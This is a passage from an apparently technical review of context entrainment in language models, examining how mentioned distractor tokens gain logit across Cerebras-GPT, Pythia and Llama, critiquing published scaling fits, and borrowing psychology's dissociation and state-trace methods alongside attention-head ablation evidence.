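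The published margins for Pythia don't equal the gold token's logit minus the distractor's. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a false statement raised the distractor's logit by 2.06 and the gold token's by 3.34. The true answer's lead should have grown by 1.28, but the same table shows it shrinking by 0.77. Perhaps the averages cover different sets of prompts. After a false statement, the true answer's lead calculated from the logits is 1.95 in the smallest Pythia model and 5.47 in the largest, while the published margins are 0.90 and 4.14.

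The main contrast holds with either the original or the recalculated figures. In the recalculated figures, false statements caused a loss of 1.76 in the smallest Pythia model and helped the largest, while the loss from random words rose from 1.39 to 2.42. The recalculated losses from related statements look much less regular. From the smallest model to the largest, they are 1.46, 0.93, 0.42, 1.31, 0.24 and 0.86.

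A second problem affects the power laws that Kukreja and colleagues fitted to the margin remaining with the context in place. After related statements in Cerebras-GPT, this margin climbed steadily with model size from -4.09 to +4.37, so the models went from preferring the distractor to preferring the right answer. The published fit has an exponent of +0.08 and an R² of 0.055, which suggests that size made no difference. Those figures can be reproduced only by dropping the minus signs before fitting, which turns the steady climb into a fall followed by a rise. A straight line fitted to the signed margins would have shown the improvement.

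### A large shift behind an unchanged answer

Even a clean measurement of entrainment doesn't show whether the model answers wrongly. The largest Cerebras-GPT model boosts a random word from the context more than the smallest does, but is less likely to give it as an answer. This is because the correct answer's lead over the random word without the context is 4.15 larger in the largest model, while the context reduces that lead by only 1.45 more.

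Niu and colleagues provide a clear example with questions about capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a statement about another country moved the distractor's average rank among all tokens from 1,757 to 37.5. The gold token's margin over the distractor fell from 10.76 to 7.69, which lowered the odds in its favour from roughly 47,000:1 to 2,200:1. The gold token still had an average rank of exactly 1.00 with and without the added statement, so it ranked first on every test prompt.

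An average margin can also hide failures. If the margins of individual prompts followed a bell curve around 8.24 with a standard deviation of 4, the model would still prefer the random word on about 2% of them. A developer would want to find those prompts but couldn't identify them from the mean. In Liu and Chu's free-generation results, one base model's accuracy collapsed after a true but irrelevant statement, which is a reason not to treat a large average margin as proof of safety.

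Counting wrong answers has the opposite weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda note that accuracy and rank don't register changes that fail to cross a threshold, and can make whichever small change crosses it look responsible for the whole effect. The BERT experiments with misprimes had this problem. A study of entrainment needs the margin to show how strongly the context affected the model, and the share of prompts where the gold token stayed first to show how often that effect changed the answer.

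### Ceilings on probability

A logit can rise without limit, but a probability can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't exceed 0. If one token's logit rises by 2 while all other logits stay fixed, the token's log-probability therefore rises less when the token was already likely.

| Starting probability | New probability | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.73% | 0.6 | 1.99 |
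| 50% | 88% | 38 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 | 0.09 |

The middle row looks most affected when the change is measured in percentage points, and the top row when it is measured in log-probability. An experimenter comparing distractors with different starting probabilities could therefore reach either conclusion, even if every distractor received the same push.

This most affects Liu and Chu's measurement, which is the average gain in log-probability over a whole sentence. After the first few words of a repeated sentence, a model may be almost certain of the rest. The log-probability with the context is then close to 0 for most tokens, so the gain mainly reflects how surprising the sentence was without the context.

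In the Qwen3 family, the gain for opinion statements fell from 3.91 per token in the smallest model to 3.35 in the largest. This could happen even if both models were equally prone to copying. If both gave each repeated token a probability of 95%, a rise in the typical probability without context, from 1.9% in the small model to 3.3% in the large one, would account for the whole fall. A better model of ordinary English might well show such a rise.

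Ceilings could also explain part of the split between true and false statements in the same study. If larger models assign higher probabilities to true sentences without context than smaller models do, and lower probabilities to false ones, then context has less room to raise the probabilities of the true sentences and more room to raise those of the false ones. Comparing the log-probabilities before the context was added would show how much of the split this explains.

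The usual remedy is to replace probability with log-odds, which has no ceiling:

```
log-odds of t = log( p(t) / (1 - p(t)) )
```

In every row of the table above, the log-odds rise by exactly 2. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes using log-odds to separate several fragments of a picture that an image classifier had given probabilities so close to 1 that they barely differed. For a language model, log-odds compare a token with all other tokens together, so they complement the margin, which compares it with only one other token.

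### Contexts that repeat the query

The most serious confound in the prompts is probably the wording that the context and query share. Kukreja and colleagues illustrate their method with five queries, each with four contexts. For four of the five queries, the false statement contains the entire query, word for word, immediately before the distractor, as in "Sushi is a traditional dish from China" and "The Colosseum is located in Athens." The related statement usually changes only the subject.

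| Context | Example before "The capital of Germany is" | Query wording just before the distractor | Exponent for the distractor's rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | All of it | -0.33 |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | All but the country | -0.13 |
| Irrelevant | Dolphins are mammals. | None | +0.09 |
| Random | Telescope. | None | +0.22 |

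Kukreja and colleagues explain the order of the exponents by semantic coherence. But only the first two contexts contain repeated wording, and the sign of the exponent changes between those and the last two. A model that completes patterns by induction would treat the two groups differently without using their meaning.

Repetition isn't a complete explanation either, because it doesn't by itself predict that the rise after false statements shrinks as models get larger. That would happen only if larger models relied less on exact matches or had better evidence to outweigh them.

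The paper doesn't make entirely clear how much wording the related contexts shared with the query. Elsewhere, its example of a related context for the Berlin query is "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." That sentence introduces the same distractor but shares almost no wording with the query, so it should trigger much less induction. Averages over contexts like this may differ from averages over contexts that share more of the query's wording.

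Two changes to the prompt would separate the effect of wording from that of meaning. The first is to reword the false claim, as in "Germany has its government in Munich." If the decline with model size depends on repeated wording, this should weaken it. The second is to keep the wording but make the answer absurd, as in "The capital of Germany is Telescope." If the decline depends on how plausible the answer is, it should differ between "Telescope" and "Munich."

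### Length, position and the kind of word

A random context is one word long, while a false statement typically has five or six, and the extra words can have effects unrelated to the distractor. Padding the random context with neutral words would equalise the length, but the padding also needs testing on its own, because irrelevant sentences can lower the right answer's logit.

The distractor's position also varies. It usually ends the context, but in "Triangles have three sides." the distractor is "three", which comes in the middle. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of position in seven open models. They placed the same token at regular intervals in a string of random tokens, ended the prompt with that token and measured the probability of each token that had followed it earlier. They averaged over thousands of random prompts so that no particular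 word could favour one position.

Every model gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed the repeated one, but the positions that gained most differed between models. Mistral gave more to tokens that followed later occurrences, and Falcon-Mamba gave more to those that followed earlier ones. Gemma gave the most to tokens in the middle of the prompt when there were few repetitions and to those at the end when there were many. Researchers comparing model families could therefore mistake a bias towards recent text for a difference in copying.

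In a second experiment, Bajaj and colleagues hid five short sequences in a long random text, 200 tokens apart, and repeated the beginning of one of them at the end. The five sequences shared a token, so the model had to use the other token in the cue to pick the right continuation. The probability of that continuation again depended on the sequence's position, and in several models, including Llama and Mistral, it was generally highest for sequences near the end. Retrieved documents are often much longer than the one-sentence contexts of entrainment studies, so position probably matters more in practice than in those studies.

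The scored words also differ in kind. "Munich" belongs to the category the query asks for and fits its grammar, while "telescope" is outside the category and would need an article before it. A single process that weighs each word by its fit would therefore treat the two differently. The words differ in frequency as well, because Niu and colleagues took their random words from ordinary English text, where common words appear far more often than the names of companies or constellations.

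The way words split into tokens can also distort the comparison. Kukreja and colleagues list "Tim Cook" as the distractor for a query about the head of Tesla, but a logit belongs to one token. If the scored token is "Tim", its logit isn't specific to Tim Cook. Many models also use different tokens for a word with and without a space before it. A random word that opens the prompt has no space before it, while the same word in the answer does. In such a model, the scored token might never have appeared in the context, which would make the random condition a weaker test of exact copying than it seems. Experimenters can avoid this mismatch by comparing token IDs instead of spellings.

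A handful of large relations will also dominate any average that counts every prompt equally. Both studies allow at most 100,000 prompts per relation, but a relation with 24 facts yields only 552 pairs of different facts, while one with a few hundred facts reaches the limit. In Kukreja and colleagues' check without context, the gold token's average logit is similar across all four sets of prompts and grows at nearly the same rate in each, so the sets seem about equally difficult. However, this check covers only the gold tokens, and the drift described above is in the distractors.

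### One label for different prompts

Some results look more comparable than they are because "counterfactual" has two meanings. Kukreja and colleagues write that they built their data with the same method as Niu and colleagues to make the results directly comparable. But only the false statements in Kukreja and colleagues' data contradict the right answer to the query. Publishing a few complete prompts with each average would prevent most of this confusion, and so would labels that describe the prompt, such as "false, same subject, same wording".

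### Seven models and a line

A power law has two adjustable constants, so the seven Cerebras-GPT models leave five degrees of freedom and the six Pythia models leave four. Each size has only one model, so any peculiarity of a single training run looks like an effect of size. Such a peculiarity may explain the high logits of the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

A power law can fit with a high R² and still be the wrong curve, and the measured points level off in the larger models. For false statements, the slope on logarithmic scales was -0.43 up to 2.7 billion parameters and -0.04 above that. For random words, it was 0.46 between 590 million and 2.7 billion parameters and no more than about 0.07 below and above that range.

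Any forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. The measured rise after a false statement is 2.30 at 13 billion parameters. At 130 billion, the published exponent predicts a rise of about 1.1, while the slope of the last part of the curve predicts about 2.1, almost no improvement. Nothing in the data favours the first forecast, but the flattening could equally be a quirk of three particular models. Testing more sizes, with several training runs at each, would help far more than adding many more prompts.

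### A better-matched experiment

Most of these problems have a common remedy, which is to compare two distractors that take turns being mentioned. Suppose the query is still "The capital of Germany is". Munich and Dresden are both German cities and both wrong answers. The experimenter runs each context twice, once with each city, and scores both cities both times:

```
effect of mention =
  1/2 × { [logit(Munich) - logit(Dresden)] when the context names Munich
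        - [logit(Munich) - logit(Dresden)] when the context names Dresden }
```

If Munich leads Dresden by 3 when the context names Munich and trails by 1 when it names Dresden, the effect of being mentioned is 2. Munich's built-in advantage of 1 cancels out, as does any shift shared by all tokens. The calculation doesn't use a measurement without a context, so a change in length or the presence of extra text can't distort the result. The result measures how much more the context boosts the city it names than a similar city it doesn't name.

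The experimenter can then vary the claim and the wording separately. Each of these contexts has six words, ends with the distractor, and has a matching version with Dresden in place of Munich.

| Claim | Wording close to the query | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| False, and contradicts the right answer | The capital of Germany is Munich. | Germany has its government in Munich. |
| False, about another country's capital | The capital of Austria is Munich. | Austria has its government in Munich. |
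| True | A city in Germany is Munich. | Germany has a city called Munich. |
| False, about a city's location | A city in Austria is Munich. | Austria has a city called Munich. |

The first two rows differ in whether the falsehood answers the query, and the last two in whether the statement is true. Comparing the columns shows how much the repeated wording contributes. If mention has a smaller effect in the first row than in the second, even in the right-hand column, repeated wording can't explain the difference. The match isn't perfect, because a statement about Germany has to name Germany, and that word is also in the query. Separating falsity from surprise would still require obscure true statements.

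A parallel set with two unsuitable words, such as "telescope" and "blanket", would measure copying when neither word is a plausible answer. The words in each pair should have the same number of tokens, a similar frequency and similar logits without context. Neutral filler before and after the context would vary the distractor's distance from the query. Averaging over many random fillers, as Bajaj and colleagues did, would keep the filler's content from affecting the results.

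When comparing models, the experimenter should average within each relation before averaging over relations, and compare prompts whose distractors start equally far behind the gold token. The experimenter must also select the prompts before measuring. Zheng and Shi kept only prompts where the context did noticeable harm, which suits a search for ways to undo the harm but would inflate an estimate of its size.

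The experiment needs only the logits of two cities and the gold token, and the 13 Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models in the existing study are all open. Running it on these models would show whether the opposite trends persist when the prompts match, before anyone spends money on larger ones.

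## When opposite trends are evidence of two mechanisms

In both model families that Kukreja and colleagues tested, larger models boost a random word more and a false answer less. This seems to involve two processes, since it's hard to picture one process getting stronger and weaker at once. Psychologists have relied on similar inferences since the 19th century because they can rarely observe mental processes directly, and they have found several ways such inferences fail.

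### Dissociations in psychology

A dissociation is a pattern in which a factor affects two measures differently. The table gives the main kinds.

| Kind | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single | A factor changes one measure but not the other | A brain injury impairs memory for events but not for learned skills |
| Double | Two factors each change a different measure | Damage to the hippocampus impairs memory for events, and damage to the striatum impairs memory for skills |
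| Crossed | One factor moves two measures in opposite directions | Greater model size raises the boost to a random word and lowers the boost to a false answer |

A single dissociation, in which a patient loses one ability but keeps another, may mean only that one task is harder. If remembering events takes more of some general ability than riding a bicycle does, a mild injury will affect memory first. That explanation fails when another patient shows the reverse pattern, which is why neuropsychologists such as Tim Shallice gave double dissociations so much weight.

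Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. Suppose one ability runs from 0 to 10, and task A improves with it only up to 5 while task B improves only above 5. An injury that lowers the ability from 10 to 6 harms only task B. In a patient who started with less of the ability, an injury that lowers it from 4 to 1 harms only task A. The two patients form a double dissociation, although they differ only in their level of one ability.

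A double dissociation can also arise inside a connected network. *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) cites a 1995 study by David Plaut as evidence that a model that seems to be a single black box can produce one. Plaut damaged a simulated network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Damage to the connections leading from spelling mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the connections that refined a half-formed meaning mainly impaired concrete words. Neither set of connections was reserved for one kind of word, and random damage to either set could produce either deficit. The double dissociation therefore reflected real structure in the network, namely its distinct pathways, rather than separate stores for abstract and concrete words.

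*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that, even when a system has modules, double dissociations typically won't reveal them. The psychologist Nick Chater also rejects double dissociation as a general method for finding modules, but he says even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model can't reproduce it. For language models, then, the kind of dissociation the two trends form matters less than which explanations they rule out.

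Most of this debate concerns damage, but comparing models of different sizes doesn't involve damage. A lesion affects a known place, while a 13-billion-parameter model differs from a 111-million-parameter one throughout. Feucht and colleagues provide a closer parallel to a lesion study. They switched off two sets of attention heads in turn and impaired different copying tasks.

### The argument, premise by premise

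The case for two mechanisms rests on five premises:

1. The rise of a random word measures copying alone.
2. The rise of a false answer measures the same copying minus filtering.
3. As models grow, the random word's rise increases and the false answer's rise decreases.
4. No single process could produce both trends.
5. If a model performs two functions, it has two mechanisms for them.

The claim that a random word escapes filtering seems odd. "Telescope" is a far less suitable capital of Germany than "Munich", so a filter that holds back unsuitable words should act on it first. Kukreja and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing that the filter acts on content that conflicts with stored knowledge, since a lone word asserts nothing that could conflict. That is coherent, but it makes the filter a detector of false statements rather than of unsuitable words. If the filter does act on "Telescope",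 the random word's rise is also net of filtering, and its growth could mean that filtering has weakened.

The subtraction in the second premise gives impossible results when taken literally. If copying adds equally to both words, the amount of filtering is the random word's rise minus the false answer's rise, which is negative in every Cerebras-GPT model and in all but the two largest Pythia models. The account therefore needs a third influence that favours the false answer, such as induction from the repeated wording:

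```
rise of random word  = copying
rise of false answer = copying + support from the wording - filtering
```

With three unknowns and only two measurements, the trends can't separate stronger filtering from weaker support.

The trends are the strongest part of the argument because they appear in both model families and also hold in the margin. However, each Cerebras-GPT model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were also trained on more text, and the trend in that family can't be attributed to size alone. Pythia is a cleaner test of size because every model was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

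The argument depends most on the fourth premise. In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij worked out what an experimenter must assume before a given pattern excludes a single process. Opposite trends in two measures exclude a single process on their own only if strengthening that process would move both measures in the same direction. This assumption is reasonable for a process that adds the same amount to the logit of every earlier token, since strengthening it would raise "Telescope" and "Munich" together, but not for a process that responds to the word and its context. Such a process can improve by boosting one word more and the other less.

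The last premise fails because one mechanism can perform two functions, as a dimmer switch does.

### A single process that learns how words recur

A believable one-process explanation has to give a reason for the two trends. One possible reason is that words recur within a text. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church split news stories in half and counted how often a word from the first half appeared again in the second. Of the 1,143 Associated Press stories from 1990 with "hostages" in the first half, 638 (56%) also had it in the second, compared with only 0.7% of stories without it in the first half.

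The size of the effect depends on the word. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common in the 1990 stories, but "Kennedy" recurred in the second half of 27% of the stories that had already used it, and "except" in 4.9%. "Noriega", the name of Panama's ruler, recurred in 71%, and "John" in 18%. Church found that a word's frequency affects the chance of a first mention but hardly affects the chance of a second, which depends more on the word's content. These percentages are much higher than the chance that the word comes next, because they count a recurrence anywhere in the second half.

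Speech-recognition researchers built this fact into their programs long before modern language models. A cache model keeps a store of recent words and mixes two estimates:

```
p(w) = λ · p_recent(w) + (1 - λ) · p_general(w)
```

Here p_recent comes from the stored words, p_general comes from a large body of training text, and λ sets the weight of the store. This is mechanical copying, because the meanings of the stored words don't affect p_recent. Even so, this mechanism can produce opposite trends. In this invented example, the store always adds 0.001 to a mentioned word's probability (λ is 0.01 and p_recent is 0.1). The larger model differs only in that it separates plausible capitals from other words more accurately.

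| Word and model | Probability without context | Probability with context | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Telescope", small model | 0.00020 | 0.00120 | 1.8 |
| "Telescope", large model | 0.00005 | 0.00105 | 3.0 |
| "Munich", small model | 0.0020 | 0.0030 | 0.40 |
| "Munich", large model | 0.0100 | 0.0109 | 0.09 |

The boost to the random word grows with size and the boost to the false answer shrinks, even though the copying stays the same and there is no filtering. The starting values also move in the same direction as the Cerebras-GPT baselines. But a plain cache can't be the full explanation, because it always gives the less likely word the larger gain, and in Cerebras-GPT the false answer gained more even though it was the likelier word.

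A better rival explanation is that the model estimates how likely each earlier word is to come next, given the word and its context. A small model might do this crudely, by repeating whatever followed the same wording earlier in the text. If the text has already said "The capital of Germany is Munich", this rule strongly favours "Munich" when "The capital of Germany is" appears again. It barely boosts "Telescope" when that is the only word so far. With more capacity and training, the model could learn that the first word of a text often names its topic and returns later, so it would boost "Telescope" more. It could also learn that writers seldom repeat a fact in the same words right after stating it, and that widely known facts are usually reported correctly. Both would reduce the boost to "Munich".

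A single number can represent this improvement. Let q be 0 for the crude estimate and 1 for the refined one, and take the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models as the two ends:

```
rise of random word  = (1 - q) · 0.82 + q · 1.97
rise of false answer = (1 - q) · 9.69 + q · 2.30
```

At q = 0.5, the random word rises by 1.4 and the false answer by 6.0. As q grows, the first rise gets larger and the second gets smaller, so a single changing quantity is enough to produce opposite trends. The straight-line version fits the middle model sizes badly. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the random word rose by 1.28, which implies q = 0.4 and a rise of 6.7 for the false answer, but the measured rise was 4.54. Replacing the lines with curves would repair the fit, but this flexibility is also a weakness of the rival explanation, because curves of any shape can fit almost any pair of steady trends.

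Someone could object that the rival account also contains a filter, since in it the model uses meaning to lower its estimate for "Munich". That's fair as a description of function, but the accounts differ on the mechanism. In the filtering account, copying happens first and a separate step then suppresses the word, while in the rival account the model makes a single estimate that already reflects meaning. Only the filtering account implies that a researcher could disable the filter and leave the copying intact.

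If copying ignores meaning, and "Kennedy" and "except" start from similar logits, both words should gain equally from a mention. Under the rival explanation, the model has learned how words recur, so "Kennedy" should gain more, and the difference should widen as models improve. Kukreja and colleagues took their random words from a corpus of ordinary English, so anyone with the score for each prompt could test this by sorting the words by recurrence rate, without running a model again.

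Related words offer a weaker test. Church found that words absent from the first half of a story but present in similar stories were more likely than usual to appear in the second half, though the increase was smaller than for repeated words. A model that has learned this pattern should make "lens" more likely after "Telescope." But a model that copies blindly and boosts related words through a separate process would do the same.

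### One falling curve

State-trace analysis tests whether a single underlying variable could account for two measures. It was developed for human experiments, and Titz (2025), in *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement*, used it to argue that the Big Five personality tests don't rest on five underlying dimensions. The experimenter plots one measure against the other, with a point for each condition. For the scaling results each model is a condition, and the measures are the rises of the random word and the false answer:

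```
rise of random word  = g1(v)
rise of false answer = g2(v)
```

If g1 always increases with the single underlying variable v and g2 always decreases, ranking the models by one rise must give exactly the reverse of ranking them by the other. The points on the plot then lie along one falling curve. This holds whatever the exact shapes of g1 and g2. For example, taking logarithms of the rises would change the shape of the curve but not the ranking.

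| Cerebras-GPT | Random word | False answer | Pythia | Random word | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 0.82 | 9.69 | 410M | 1.68 | 4.85 |
| 256M | 0.89 | 7.99 | 1B | 1.66 | 3.91 |
| 590M | 0.87 | 6.50 | 1.4B | 1.91 | 3.63 |
| 1.3B | 1.28 | 4.54 | 2.8B | 2.25 | 2.93 |
| 2.7B | 1.76 | 2.46 | 6.9B | 2.36 | 2.34 |
| 6.7B | 1.93 | 2.77 | 12B | 2.78 | 2.06 |
| 13B | 1.97 | 2.30 | | | |

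Seven Cerebras-GPT models form 21 pairs, and in 19 of them the model with the larger rise for the random word has the smaller rise for the false answer. In one exception, the 256- and 590-million-parameter models differ by only 0.02 on the random word. In the other, both rises are slightly larger at 6.7 billion parameters than at 2.7 billion. In Pythia, 14 of the 15 pairs follow the same pattern, and the exception again depends on a difference of 0.02. Within each family, the points therefore lie close to a falling curve that one variable could produce.

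Over the whole range of model sizes, the margin lost to a random word and the margin lost to a false statement move in opposite directions. But between 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters in Cerebras-GPT, both losses grew, from 1.17 to 1.78 for a random word and from 1.11 to 1.67 for a false statement. Dunn and Kirsner called this pattern a reversed association and proposed it as better evidence for separate processes than a dissociation. With only one training run at each size, though, the reversal could be an accident of a single model.

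Inferring two processes from a reversed association also requires that each measure only rise or only fall as the underlying process strengthens. Training probably violates this requirement. An untrained model should boost neither word much, and the smallest trained model boosts both, so both boosts first grow together. They then separate between the smallest trained model and the largest. This pattern would count as a reversed association, yet a single process that first learns a crude rule and then refines it would produce it. Ashby and Bamber make the general point that a single varying quantity can trace a curve that bends back on itself, and they criticise other researchers for treating every such curve as a sign of two quantities.

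### Crossing size with training length

An experiment that varies only size can't reveal a second variable. If copying and filtering are separate but both depend only on size, then each size determines both, and the points still follow one curve. Kadlec and van Rooij show how to rewrite a two-process model as a single-process one when one process determines the other, but they add that two linked processes may still be distinct. So the falling curve doesn't support the one-process account over the two-process one.

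A second factor could separate them if it affected the two processes in different proportions. Training length is the obvious choice, because the Pythia developers published checkpoints from throughout training at every size. The important comparison is between a small model late in training and a large model early in training that boost the random word equally. If one variable controls both rises, the two models must also boost the false answer equally. These numbers are invented:

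| Model | Random word's rise | False answer's rise, one variable | False answer's rise, two variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, short training | 0.8 | 9 | 9 |
| Small, long training | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Large, short training | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Large, long training | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |

Comparing the two published families gives a rough idea of how a second variable would show up. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model boosted the random word by 0.49 more and the false answer by 0.47 more than the 2.7-billion-parameter Cerebras-GPT model, so no single falling curve can pass through both points. But the families differ in their training text, their tokens and perhaps the scale of their logits, so this second variable may have nothing to do with filtering.

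In psychology, this method has often failed to support claims of two mechanisms. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) applied it to experiments that other researchers had cited as evidence for two systems of reasoning or of category learning. At most 6 of 16 tests on reasoning required a second variable, and only under an optimistic assumption about how much people varied. The closest parallel to the scaling result is 13 datasets on category learning in which a factor supposedly affected two tasks in different, often opposite, ways. Only one required a second variable, and it came from an experiment in which pressure to perform improved one kind of learning and impaired the other.

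These failures don't prove that a single process was at work. Some of the experiments had only four conditions, too few to reveal a departure from the curve. Averaging can also make one variable look like two. Stephens and colleagues describe an apparent second variable in category learning that disappeared once researchers separated people who had learned the task well from those who hadn't. The same could happen with language models if longer training changes how many of the relations a model knows, so it would be wise to plot each relation separately before averaging.

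Even a clear departure from the curve would show only that more than one underlying quantity varies, not how many mechanisms are at work. Ashby and Bamber illustrate this with a cannon. An experimenter varies the angle of the barrel, the amount of powder and the weight of the ball, then records the ball's greatest height, its time in the air and the distance it travels. Two numbers, the horizontal and vertical speeds at which the ball leaves the barrel, determine all three results. One observer might see a single process governed by Newton's laws. Another might separate the process that sets the speed from the one that sets the direction, and a third might separate vertical motion, which gravity affects, from horizontal motion. All three views are reasonable and consistent with the same plot.

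In a language model, the second quantity might be how plausible "Munich" was before the context mentioned it. Testing different combinations of model size and training length could then give results that depart from the curve, even if the models had only one way of boosting earlier words.

### Process dissociation

State-trace analysis is a way to infer how many quantities vary. In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced a different method, process dissociation, which assumes two processes and estimates how much each contributes. He observed that hardly any task depends on one process alone. In a typical memory experiment, people study a list of words and then complete word fragments. Experimenters tell them either to use a studied word if they can (the inclusion instruction) or to avoid studied words (the exclusion instruction). Deliberate recollection helps people follow either instruction,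 while automatic influence makes studied words come to mind in both cases.

Let C be the probability that the controlled process succeeds and A the probability that the automatic one produces the studied word:

```
inclusion = C + (1 - C) · A
exclusion =     (1 - C) · A

C = inclusion - exclusion
A = exclusion / (1 - C)
```

To adapt this to a language model, an experimenter could mention a word in the context and tell the model either to use it (inclusion) or to avoid it (exclusion). Suppose the model gives the word in 80% of its answers under inclusion and 30% under exclusion. Then C = 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5, and A = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. On this reading, the model controls its answer half the time and would copy the word 60% of the time without that control.

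The estimate of A assumes that the two processes are independent, meaning that copying is equally likely whether or not control succeeds. The exclusion answers reveal copying only in the half of cases where control failed. In the other half, the copying rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. Assuming independence gives 0.6. This assumption is doubtful for a language model, because a confusing prompt could both weaken control and encourage copying.

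The equations are also valid only if control works equally well under both instructions. Language models told to avoid a secret word's themes have overcorrected, which suggests that an instruction to avoid something can do more than stop copying. If overcorrection lowered the exclusion figure from 0.3 to 0.1, C would rise to 0.7 and A would fall to 0.33, so copying would seem to have nearly halved even though only the reaction to the instruction had changed. The estimates also need correcting if the model would sometimes give the word without having seen it.

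Small base models such as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia follow instructions poorly, but a version of the test without instructions could work for them. In the inclusion prompt, the context names the right answer ("The capital of Germany is Berlin."), and in the exclusion prompt it names a wrong one ("The capital of Germany is Munich."). The model answers "Berlin" after the first if it either uses its stored knowledge or copies. It answers "Munich" after the second only if its stored knowledge doesn't decide the answer and it copies. C then estimates how often stored knowledge decides the answer, which is closer to semantic filtering than following an instruction is. It is still doubtful that stored knowledge and copying are independent, since a model might copy more readily when it doesn't know the capital.

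Neither version can test whether there are two processes, because the equations turn any two suitable percentages into values for C and A. A single predictor that assigned "Berlin" a high probability of recurring and "Munich" a lower one could also give the answers 80% and 30% of the time, and the equations would still return 0.5 for control and 0.6 for copying.

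## What interventions inside models confirm and correct

Methods that use only outputs can estimate how much copying and filtering would each contribute if both existed, but they can't switch either one off. With an open model, a researcher can change numbers partway through the computation, let the rest run as usual and see how the output changes. Six such studies are relevant to copying. Their main experiments used models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of December 2026.

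### Switching parts off and swapping them

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads. At every position in the text, a head assigns weights (its attention) to the earlier positions. It gathers information from the positions with the most weight and adds it to a running list of numbers. The final state of this list determines the logits. Researchers can intervene in several ways.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | Main risk |
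|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Sets a head's output to zero | Later layers may never have met a zero there, so the model can misbehave for unrelated reasons |
| Mean ablation | Replaces the output with its average over other prompts | The average may still carry some of the behaviour |
| Activation replacement | Inserts the output the head gave on another prompt | The other prompt can bring in information of its own |
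| Parameter transplant | Gives a head the parameters it has at another point in training | The rest of the model may not fit the new head |
| Steering | Adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations | A large addition can make the text incoherent |

If ablating a head changes a behaviour, the head contributes to that behaviour on the prompts tested. The ablation doesn't show how the head contributes, as Zheng and Shi acknowledge about their own results.

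### Thirty-six heads for capital cities

Niu and colleagues searched for the heads behind entrainment in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 of them. They gave every head an on-off switch and, for each relation, optimised all the switches together to increase the gold token's margin over the distractor while keeping the number of heads switched off small. For country capitals, this switched off 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. The table shows averages on test prompts not used in the search.

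| | Original, no context | Original, with context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor's rank | 1,756.7 | 37.5 | 1,707.3 | 1,289.6 |
| Distractor's logit | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Gold token's logit | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Margin | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |

The context raises the distractor's logit by 4.24 with the heads on but only 0.14 with them off, so a small part of the model accounts for nearly all of this effect on these prompts. The context still raises the right answer's logit with the heads off, by 1.72 compared with 1.17 when they are on. A sentence about another country's capital therefore has at least two effects that an experimenter can separate, as the behavioural scores had suggested.

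However, the ablation did more than undo the distraction. It raised the margin to 13.20, above the 10.76 that the intact model had with no context. Of the 2.44 excess, 0.86 appears even without context, and the other 1.58 comes from the context now helping on balance. This result was likely because the search favoured any widening of the margin, even past its original value.

Ablation overshot by more in other relations. For the inside colour of fruit, it raised the margin with context from 0.97 to 11.16, although the intact model's margin without context averages only about 2.4 on the full dataset. Comparing the published averages in this way shows an overshoot in all 15 relations. Some of the heads probably support the distractor for reasons unrelated to its mention in the context, for instance because they promote every common colour.

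One example also complicates the idea that these heads copy tokens. The prompt falsely gives Moscow as Germany's capital and then asks for Nigeria's. In the intact model, "Berlin" ranked second and "Moscow" fourth. With the 36 heads off, they fell to 53rd and 68th. "Berlin" isn't in the prompt, so its high rank must have come from an association with Germany. This is a single prompt, but turning off the heads lowered an associated word as well as a copied one, which is a reason not to equate entrainment heads with mechanical copying.

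Niu and colleagues report that the ablation had little effect on other abilities. Accuracy on spelling correction, translation and arithmetic mostly fell by 3 percentage points or less when a correct answer anywhere in the model's top three counted. The evidence on recalling facts is less clear. In the published table, top-3 and top-10 accuracy after ablation are identical for all 15 relations, which is unlikely to be a coincidence and may be an error. When only the model's first choice counted, accuracy at naming a landmark's country fell from 72.0% to 54.5%, while accuracy at naming a country's language rose from 37.0% to 60.3%. Niu and colleagues consider first-choice accuracy unreliable because some questions have several good answers (apples can be red or green). This explanation fits the landmark results less well, because a landmark is usually in only one country.

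### Separate heads for each relation, or a shared core

The searches found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each relation. Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation rather than to the model as a whole, though their own checks weaken this conclusion.

Five more searches for country capitals produced sets of 60 to 96 heads. The heads shared by any two runs made up 32% to 55% of their combined heads. That is far above the 3% to 5% expected by chance, but two searches for the same relation can still differ in half or more of their heads. A difference between the sets for capitals and currencies is therefore weak evidence that the two relations use different heads. Switching off the 36 heads for capitals also widened the margin in each of the other 14 relations. For a country's largest city, the effect was almost as large as that of switching off the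 heads found for that relation (13.27 against 13.35). For company headquarters, it was much smaller (6.81 against 14.68).

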